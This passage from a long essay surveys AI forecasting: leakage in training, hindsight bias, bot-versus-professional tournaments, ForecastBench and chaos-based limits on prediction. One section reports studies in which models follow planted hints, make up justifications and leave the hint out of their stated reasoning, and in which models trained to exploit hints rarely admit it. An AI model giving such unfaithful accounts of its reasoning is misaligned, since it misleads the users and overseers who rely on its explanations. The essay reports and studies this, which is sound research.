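Before training, GLM-4.5-Air picked the right answer nearly twice as often as random guessing, yet its Brier score was only slightly better than if it had given every answer the same probability. It had useful knowledge but was poor at estimating how likely its answers were to be right. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by giving different models the same articles. The trained version's Brier score was better than the untrained version's by about 0.06, while articles found by the trained version improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to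 0.016. Most of the gain came from turning the same evidence into better probabilities, which the clinicians in Meehl's comparisons also did poorly.

Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, which improved by 0.072 compared with training on one date. Forecasts made within three days improved by only 0.017. Feedback on about a thousand events was enough to improve a weak forecaster, but the trained model still did worse than the crowd's forecast on a logarithmic score.

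The scoring rule also shapes what a model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, with five rules, all of which reward honest forecasts. Most versions beat the original model. The version trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score, and the one trained on a logarithmic score was the best calibrated.

#### When the answer leaks

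The method depends on keeping the answer from the model, but answers can leak in several ways, including through the question itself. Chandak and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions to avoid this, but more than 40% of the questions they selected still included the answer word for word. Rewriting removed about 90% of these cases, and a text search caught the rest. A model they trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

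Search engines can also leak later knowledge, even when limited to older pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. One result had the wrong date. Another explained how the Electoral College works, and it probably would not have appeared without the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimated that 1.65% of its search results revealed later knowledge, too few to affect its scores materially. The choice of question can also be a clue, because people who write questions from later news ask about things that turned out to matter.

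The model may also remember the outcome instead of predicting it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that a model, given only the date, gave a 97% probability that Amazon's capital spending rose in the third quarter of 2020. Spending had risen from 5.5% to 9.0% of the company's assets. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that this can happen even if the model never saw the exact question, because any text written after the event can reveal the outcome. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem in training by using only events that happened after their model's public release.

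*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that rewards from live events are rare and slow to arrive. Developers can therefore wait for them, as people must, or train on past events and guard against leaks of the outcomes.

### Hindsight bias in language models

Researchers would have far more test questions if they could tell a model to ignore what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 on more than 450 resolved forecasting questions. This resembles Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students had to ignore an ending they knew.

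The models also could not ignore what they already knew. Instructing them to do so closed only 48% of the gap between their scores on questions whose answers they knew and on questions whose answers they could not have known. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because the training text mentions elections and wars so often. The models' written reasoning seldom revealed this failure, since it rarely referred to anything after the cutoff. Models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references but had larger gaps, 0.086 on the Brier scale against 0.064 for the others.

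Later questions might just be harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, when Assad fell. GPT-5.1's knowledge stopped that September, and DeepSeek-V3.2's stopped around the end of the year. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose answers neither model could have known, they scored about the same (0.23 and 0.21).

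Jhang got a different result by putting the outcome in the prompt. Models read 90 short descriptions of everyday situations and gave the probability of a possible outcome for each. In separate conversations, they were told that the outcome had happened and asked what they would have predicted from the situation alone. People's answers move towards the known outcome, but those of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved away from it by a small but statistically clear amount. Jhang does not identify the cause. The models may have seen the situations before, or the instruction to set the outcome aside may have made them overcorrect. Without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were about 4 points higher.

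The memory-updating theory can explain why the two findings differ. In Jhang's test, the outcome was one sentence in the prompt, and the model's stored knowledge had not changed. In the test by Li and colleagues, the model had learned the outcome in training, which altered its stored knowledge and left it no earlier state to return to. People show a similar difference. The volunteers tested by Salmen and colleagues could set aside an outcome they had just read in a scenario, but two weeks later their answers followed their latest judgment.

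Older models also showed hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asked models to estimate what independent evaluators would say about a case, both with and without telling them the true value, which the evaluators did not know. It found each of the 30 biases it tested, including hindsight bias, in at least some of its 20 models. More recent models appear to share some human biases in weaker form. In a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues, cited by Jhang, GPT-5 rated two things together as more likely than one of them alone in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

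### Stated reasons and real causes

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be as unreliable as the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings. Researchers test it by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer to C, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarizes work by Turpin and colleagues in which models usually picked the suggested answer, made up a justification and almost never mentioned the hint.

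Later models more often acknowledge what influenced their answers, but the rates vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the influence of a hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download on 498 exam questions with six types of hint, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method mattered more than model size. The rates also depend on how responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

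When a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer, the omission is sometimes closer to tact than to confabulation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the model's working notes with its final reply in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of cases the notes mentioned the hint but the reply left it out, and in 11.8% neither mentioned it. Nisbett and Wilson had wondered whether some of their shoppers were also withholding what had influenced them, but they had no working notes to check.

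Models also give faulty reasons without any planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model answered yes both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X.

These faults matter for step 3, but they need not harm forecasts, because a scoring rule grades only the probability, not the reasons given for it. Young cites evidence that when training taught models to exploit hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Training on resolved questions could therefore produce a model whose forecasts deserve more trust than its explanations, the opposite of what is assumed about people in step 3. Researchers can run the same model again without the hint to see whether its answer changes, which psychologists cannot do with a shopper.

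### An AI built to imitate people

Developers can also train a model directly to behave like people. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this with Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, all written out in plain English. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training better than psychologists' specialised models did.

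Centaur was trained on data from gambles, memory tests and learning games, not on forecasts of wars, so its record provides little direct evidence about step 5. But its training rewarded it for matching what people chose, whether or not they chose well.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions in some of Centaur's tasks with an order to pick a particular option. Centaur often still gave the answers that fitted the original task, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the data without fully understanding what the participants were doing. A model that imitates people could therefore make the same mistakes through a different process, so matching behaviour is only weak evidence that it works as they do.

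An AI that imitates people well may still forecast better than they do. Suppose two people read the same report, and one says an event is 30% likely while the other says 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.16, an average of 0.325. A model that has learned to give the average of their answers forecasts 45% and scores 0.3025. If the event doesn't happen, the two people average 0.225 and the model scores 0.2025. The model's score is lower, and so better, by 0.0225 either way, because averaging the forecasts removes random scatter. To reproduce that scatter, a developer would have to make the model answer as one particular person at a time.

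Averaging people's forecasts does not remove the errors they share. If nearly everyone underestimates how long a thesis will take, a model that imitates people accurately will underestimate it too. Training the same model on real completion dates would correct the error but make it a worse imitator. Developers would therefore have to choose between accurate forecasts and a faithful copy of human judgment on the questions that people get wrong.

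## How well do AI systems forecast now?

In mid-2025, professional forecasters were still much more accurate than AI systems. By the end of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions whose answers became known within a few months. Most of the leading systems do much more than ask a chatbot a question.

### What a forecasting system does

A forecasting system is usually an ordinary language model inside a program, often called a scaffold, that takes it through a research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes testing one made by the company FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, so he asked the system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three helper agents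 and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources.

The system explained that scientists would have to defeat more than 200 viruses, get treatments through trials and approval, and persuade people to use them against a mild illness. Someone would also have to measure the result, and the United States does not routinely count colds. A rival system from the company Preseen estimated the probability at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated it at 5% to 10%.

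The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the steps in a leading system, made by Cassi AI.

1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves articles and drops those that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models each make a forecast and give their reasons.
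4. Another model reads the reasons and produces the final forecast.

If asked in late November 2024 whether Assad would stay in power through the end of the year, a system like this might have looked separately at how many aircraft Russia could spare, whether Syrian soldiers were being paid, and how often rebels who capture a country's second-largest city go on to capture its capital.

Metaculus also runs dozens of simpler bots, each of which combines one model with a news search and a fixed set of instructions. Metaculus has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no, and one way it could be yes. It also reminds the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Much of this resembles the 45-minute training that the Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers.

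According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, good scaffolding helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model, but it cannot turn a weak model into a leading one. Winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. A common theme in Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* was that simple designs beat complicated ones, although many of the makers could not test this properly.

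### Bots against professionals

Metaculus compares bots with people in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, all of which had answers by the end of May. Typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It then compared the professionals with the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. For yes-or-no questions, each group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

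The bots' *head-to-head score* on such a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave. If the professionals said 60%, the bots said 50% and the event happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.50/0.60), or about −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

The earlier scores below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, added the latest one.

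| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

The professionals have won every time, but the last two wins were too narrow to be strong evidence that they forecast better. A p-value of 0.935 means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time.

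The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four tournaments, then closed most of the gap in less than a year. The confidence interval also shrank by more than half, even though the number of questions hardly changed, so the two teams' results on individual questions had become more alike. Better models were probably only part of the reason. One of Metaculus's own simple bots won the tournament in early 2025, but none of them reached the top ten in spring 2026, when bots with more elaborate scaffolds did better.

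In spring, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers, and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Only 21 questions had numerical answers from a continuous range and nine were multiple-choice, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

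Individual professional forecasters still have an edge over individual bots. In summer 2026, four of them beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The ranking adds up points, so it penalises bots that don't answer every question. In spring, one Preseen bot had the fifth-best average per question in the top 20 but came 15th after answering only 71 of the 99 questions.

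Averaging may also help bots more than it helps professionals, if bots' forecasts vary more at random. The best bot in spring scored −4.51 on its own against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But averaging works only with reasonably good forecasters. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions each season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. That July, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%, and the chance of one winning before 2030 at 95%.

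By 20 August a bot called Laertes was leading the Cup and AI held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems finished first and second, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before. De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close.

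Luck can strongly affect a ranking based on fifty questions. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. The Cup result is therefore weak evidence that the winning bot is the best forecaster in the world, but better evidence that bots as a group now belong near the top.

Metaculus's simple bots show what a model can do without an elaborate scaffold. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of them, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have come 33rd among the 1,130 people in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But most of those people answered only some of the questions, and the bot would also have come 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them. So the model, already several months old, did slightly worse than a typical committed hobbyist.

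### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. An example would be whether a share price will be higher in a month than it is today. The other half are *market questions* from sites where people bet on events or post probabilities, such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

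In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems probably forecast as well as superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked first among the AI entries, and its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41). It ranked above them on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results. The institute gives less weight to dataset questions as a test of human-like skill, because machines are well suited to looking up large amounts of data and working out base rates.

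The comparison has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. Superforecasters last took the test in July 2024, when 39 of them answered one round of questions, but AI systems have kept answering new ones. The institute adjusts for how hard each question was, but this adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes. The confidence intervals for many of the systems also overlap a great deal with those for the superforecasters, so the institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

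Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that many market questions are easier than they sound. The institute's own examples were whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Sports databases and climate records give forecasters much of what they need to answer these. Paying clients usually ask about new situations with little data.

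The institute planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026, which would solve the problem of the old baseline. In mid-November, Alexander was still citing the July result.

### Are the systems copying the market?

For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar amounts to a 36% forecast by traders, so an entrant could do well by copying the price. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a nearly perfect correlation, 0.994, with the market prices it had seen.

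In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's scoring rule to calculate what a forecaster would score by copying. The superforecasters' results illustrate the method.

1. On each question, take the forecaster's squared error and subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions with known answers, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173.
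2. Add the market's average error over all the benchmark's market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. That gives 0.0596.
3. Take the square root, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100. The superforecasters score 75.6.

A forecaster who submitted the price from the due date would have a difference of 0 in the first step and a final score of 72.3. But entrants see only the older price, which is slightly less accurate and would score 70.9.

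| Forecaster | Score on market questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Answers 50% to everything | about 50 |
| The benchmark's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models lack the search tools that entrants like Cassi's use. Without those tools or a price, they have almost no useful information about these questions. When given the price, they do worse than if they had repeated it, so most of their adjustments make the forecast worse.

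Dominus tested 527 entrants and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had seen. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for running so many tests, which is necessary because some entrants will beat the price by luck. Of the 90 that might truly be as accurate as the price, about two should come out clearly ahead of it by chance, and two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

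Dominus argues that these two deserve separate tests because other people had already named them, and on those tests both beat the price (p = 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters). The argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had the top score. If luck helped put that system on top, the same luck also makes its test result look stronger.

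Several points count in the AI systems' favour. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using a good price when one is available is sensible and isn't cheating. As Dominus acknowledges, a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying. On half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where almost any competent forecaster would agree with it. The Forecasting Research Institute had disclosed the advantage of seeing prices, and it publishes a ranking that excludes models that saw them.

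FutureEval is better evidence on this point. Bots there could not see the professionals' forecasts and still nearly matched them, although they may have found prices for some of the same events elsewhere. Betting profits are also evidence, because a system that only copies prices cannot make money from them. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting site. He also said that the easy money there was limited and his system had already taken it, which suggests that many of those prices were inaccurate.

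The objection therefore holds for most entries on ForecastBench, whose scores on market questions show little skill beyond copying the market price. It does much less to weaken the claim that the best systems forecast nearly as well as the best people, because some of the evidence for that claim comes from tests where there was no forecast to copy.

### Questions that test understanding

All these tests consist mostly of questions about what will happen. People who make decisions usually need to know what will happen *if* they take a particular action, and a good record on the first kind of question does not guarantee a good record on the second.

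A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. The blogger Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they had not fully understood what was being asked. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, and were preparing a new test.

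Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Alexander considers whether a Democratic win in 2026 makes a bad economy in 2027 more likely. Voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already weak, and it may stay weak whoever wins. Suppose a forecaster imagines 1,000 futures, with the invented figures below.

| Economy before the election | Winner | Futures | Futures with a bad economy in 2027 |
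|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Democrats | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| Weak | Republicans | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Sound | Democrats | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| Sound | Republicans | 300 | 30 (10%) |

The Democrats win in 600 of these futures, and the economy is bad in 210 of them (35%). The Republicans win in 400, and it is bad in 90 (22.5%). So the correct conditional forecast is worse if the Democrats win, although the winner makes no difference to the economy in any row. A *causal forecast* compares futures that were the same before the election. Here it would give the same chance of a bad economy whoever wins, either 60% or 10% depending on the conditions before the election.

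The table also shows how to turn conditional forecasts into a causal one by adding the facts that might influence both events and comparing cases in which those facts are the same. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. No one could ask people for that many forecasts, but an AI system can produce them for a modest fee. At least one company already does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies that show how well it works. The result would still be wrong if the forecaster left out a fact that influenced both events.

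Causal questions test understanding better than ordinary forecasting questions do. Someone who has noticed that storms follow a falling barometer can forecast storms well, but may believe that holding the needle in place would prevent them. Causal forecasts require knowing how things would have gone under different conditions, as explanations do on James Woodward's account. A system that had only learned patterns in the news could do well on ForecastBench and badly on causal questions.

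Causal forecasts of real events are hard to score because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed, for example to see whether Syria's army would have held Homs if its soldiers' pay had been raised in November 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free computer game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build up rival countries. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, such as which country has a certain technology, and play on many times from each version. The difference between the two sets of results is the effect of the change, which they can compare with the AI's forecast.

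Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the method requires only that accuracy drop by a similar amount in both from ordinary to conditional to causal questions. That is plausible but untested, and causes may be unusually easy to work out in a game with written rules.

### Questions about the distant future

Researchers can score a forecast only once its outcome is known, so tests of AI favour short horizons. The three forecasts about colds in 2040 can't be scored for years. They agreed closely, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because all three forecasters could read the same material and may share its mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues found that people's errors grew when they forecast 10 and 25 years ahead, but no AI system has a comparable long-range record yet.

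Alexander admits that a good short-term record can do little to persuade someone on a bigger question. He asked two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI that included technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. People in his movement were putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope, partly because he thought the systems were not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he noticed that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views.

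### Forecasting AI itself

Forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems, and mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000.

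OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on 8 September, solves the problem with an AI-generated proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in a finite time. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day.

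OpenAI's own staff, who had the best access to the system, did not foresee the first of these results even a week ahead. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company set a new model to work on all six open problems on 1 September. The researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

As with Assad's fall, one surprise does not show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. Some experts who spoke to Alexander doubt that AI forecasts have a special problem. But the errors he lists go mostly in one direction, which bad luck does not explain well. The users who gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Metaculus Cup also underestimated AI.

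One likely cause is the advice to favour the status quo. This is sound in politics, where a rule that predicted more of the same beat Tetlock's experts, but not in a field that changes quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated when AI would solve a Millennium Problem or substantially help to solve one. He noted that the problems were about 100 years old on average and that people had solved only one. That base rate comes from mathematicians working without powerful AI, so it was the wrong one to use by 2026.

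Mayland went beyond the base rate. He gave the most weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 40%, while the median was about 20% for both the experts and the superforecasters on the institute's panel. Hassabis was off by only a few months, though a rival company found the solution first. It would have been hard to know in advance that his remark deserved so much trust, because heads of AI companies have reasons to sound optimistic.

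Mayland's forecast for 2027 was only 2%, and it may still turn out to be right. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so neither of the 2026 proofs can qualify by the end of 2027. A forecaster could therefore earn an excellent Brier score on this question without telling readers anything about whether AI would solve one of these problems in 2026.

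### How step 5 looks now

The modest reading of step 5, that a machine can be intelligent and still forecast badly, describes the position in mid-2025 well. Language models could write working programs and essays, yet the best bots lost heavily to professional forecasters. Anyone who denied those models all intelligence because of their forecasts would have needed another explanation for everything else they could do.

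Since spring 2026, the leading AI systems have forecast far better than the typical person described in step 2, and about as well as the rare people who forecast well. If "human-like" means having a human range of abilities, this is strong evidence against the bolder reading, that we should expect a human-like AI to forecast badly because people do.

These systems are not human-like in how they work, as a defender of the prediction could point out. No person reads 212 sources in five minutes, and Cassi's system pools the answers of several models. But this doesn't make the prediction correct. Good Judgment's teams also shared their reading and pooled their forecasts, and plain models seem to reach the level of scaffolded ones some months later. Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots were about six months behind the specialised systems in November 2026.

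The best remaining evidence for the bolder reading is that AI systems underestimated AI progress, as people did. They may have done so because they learn from text by people who underestimated AI, and because some receive explicit instructions to favour the status quo. Or AI progress may be hard for any forecaster to predict, as Brown's surprise suggests. Developers could distinguish between these explanations by training a system on resolved questions about AI progress and testing whether its forecasts are still too low.

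None of these tests covers an AI that imitates human behaviour. They are scored on accuracy, so a bot that copied an average person's forecasts, including the overconfidence, would rank near the bottom.

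## How much of the future can any forecaster know?

The best AI systems and the best people now forecast about equally well. Both may be close to the limit of what can be predicted, or AI may go on to surpass people, as chess programs did in the 1990s. If nothing could forecast much better than people do, people's forecasting errors tell us little about their minds.

*Irreducible error* is the error that remains when a forecaster makes the best possible use of all obtainable information. In the Brier score, it is *p*(1 − *p*), the expected error of a forecaster who states the true chance *p* exactly. For some physical systems, researchers can estimate it.

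### Chaos

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurement grows exponentially. If the error is δ₀ at the start, then after a time *t* it is about

δ(*t*) = δ₀ × e^(λ*t*),

where λ sets how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some size Δ that makes it worthless, which happens after a time of (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, huge improvements in measurement buy only a little more time. Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day.

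| Improvement in the starting measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 times better | 2 |
| 10 times better | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times better | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 times better | 39.9 |

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives a similar result for a simple rule, in which each new number is the square of the last one minus 1.9. With an error of one ten-billionth in the starting value of 0.5, a forecaster could predict the sequence for 49 steps. An error a million times smaller extended this to 74 steps.

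In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the physicist Jeffrey Heninger (2023) used pinball to show how quickly chaos can make prediction impossible for any forecaster. Heninger imagined a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps L between them are 5 cm.

1. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance *d* when it reaches a disk. It then strikes the curved edge at a slightly different angle, off by at least *d*/R.
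2. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference.
3. By the next disk, the ball has travelled at least 5 cm, and its path is now off by at least 2L/R × *d*, which is 5 times *d*.

An error the width of an atom therefore grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in 12 bounces, reaching 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so no one can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. A better camera would not help much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more exact.

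#### Why the weather is harder still

Under the formula, meteorologists could forecast as far ahead as they liked if they could keep improving their measurements. Real weather seems to have a firmer limit, because errors at smaller scales grow faster. An error about a single thundercloud can spread within hours, while an error about a whole storm system takes days to matter. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that this can limit how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements are.

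Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a forecaster who can see only large weather systems gets five useful days. Measuring features half that size adds 63% of five days, and each further halving adds 63% of the previous gain. The 63% comes from a standard theory of turbulence. The total, 5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.3 and so on, never exceeds 13.5 days, and the tenth term adds less than two hours. Researchers cited in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* put the cap for local weather at 15 or 16 days. Present forecasts stop being useful sooner. After about 10 days, simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place, according to Heninger and Johnson (2023) in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*.

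That guess still contains information. We can predict that next January in Damascus will be wetter than July, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day. In many chaotic systems, the averages remain predictable after the details become unpredictable, so the best forecast beyond the horizon is a base rate. Heninger and Johnson add that in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

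### Limits in social life

We have no equations for politics like those for pinball, so we cannot calculate how fast errors about a government grow. Some history certainly depended on tiny causes. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If each had an even chance of being female, there was a one in eight chance that all three would be. They concluded that large-scale historical developments are too complex to forecast, calling the task "simply impossible".

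The Good Judgment Project's results suggest that useful information about events in the coming year is available well in advance. Its superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than its other volunteers were 100 days ahead. But the project's questions were narrower than asking how a century will unfold.

#### Running the same history twice

Repeating an event several times is one way to measure how much its outcome depends on chance. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with pop music. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided most visitors among eight separate worlds, where people could see how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. They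 used the choices of the remaining visitors, who saw no download counts, to measure how good the songs were.

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise a song could be a hit in one world and a failure in another. Every world had the same songs and the same kind of listener, so someone who knew everything about both before the site opened could not have predicted which songs each world would favour. Early downloads were partly luck, and they influenced later ones.

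Travis Martin, Jake Hofman, Watts and colleagues looked for the same kind of limit on Twitter in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016). They tried to predict how widely posts would spread, using hundreds of millions of posts and detailed information about who wrote them and what they contained. Their best models explained less than half of the variation, and most of their predictive power came from how widely the same person's earlier posts had spread.

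A better model might exist, so the researchers also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network whose rules they knew completely. Predictions could be very accurate if every post was equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing that was. They became much worse when posts varied slightly in appeal or the forecaster's estimate of it was slightly wrong, and real forecasters always face such conditions. The simulation supports the idea that accuracy has a low limit, though it can't show exactly where that limit is on Twitter.

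#### Why lives resist prediction

The Fragile Families Challenge did not explain why 160 teams had predicted children's lives so badly. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth and worked out where prediction errors come from. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source of error | Example | What would reduce it |
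|---|---|---|
| Events after the data were collected | A parent loses a job when the child is 12 | Nothing available when the forecast is made |
| Things nobody asked about | A neighbour helps with homework every evening | More questions |
| Things measured badly | A parent gives a rough guess at the family's income | Better questions |
| Too few families to learn from | Only a handful of children have the same combination of circumstances | More families |

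Lundberg and colleagues count the first three as irreducible error, meaning no method could remove them using the study's data. Only the first is irreducible in the stricter sense used here, which assumes the forecaster has all obtainable information. A low score in such a challenge therefore does not show that nobody could have known more. For example, a teacher who saw the child every day might have known about the neighbour.

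Irreducible error can differ between forecasters. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to Heninger's *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, uses a coin toss as an example. A person gives heads a 50% chance, but a robot with a high-speed camera may be able to work out how the coin will land.

#### The same forecasters on different subjects

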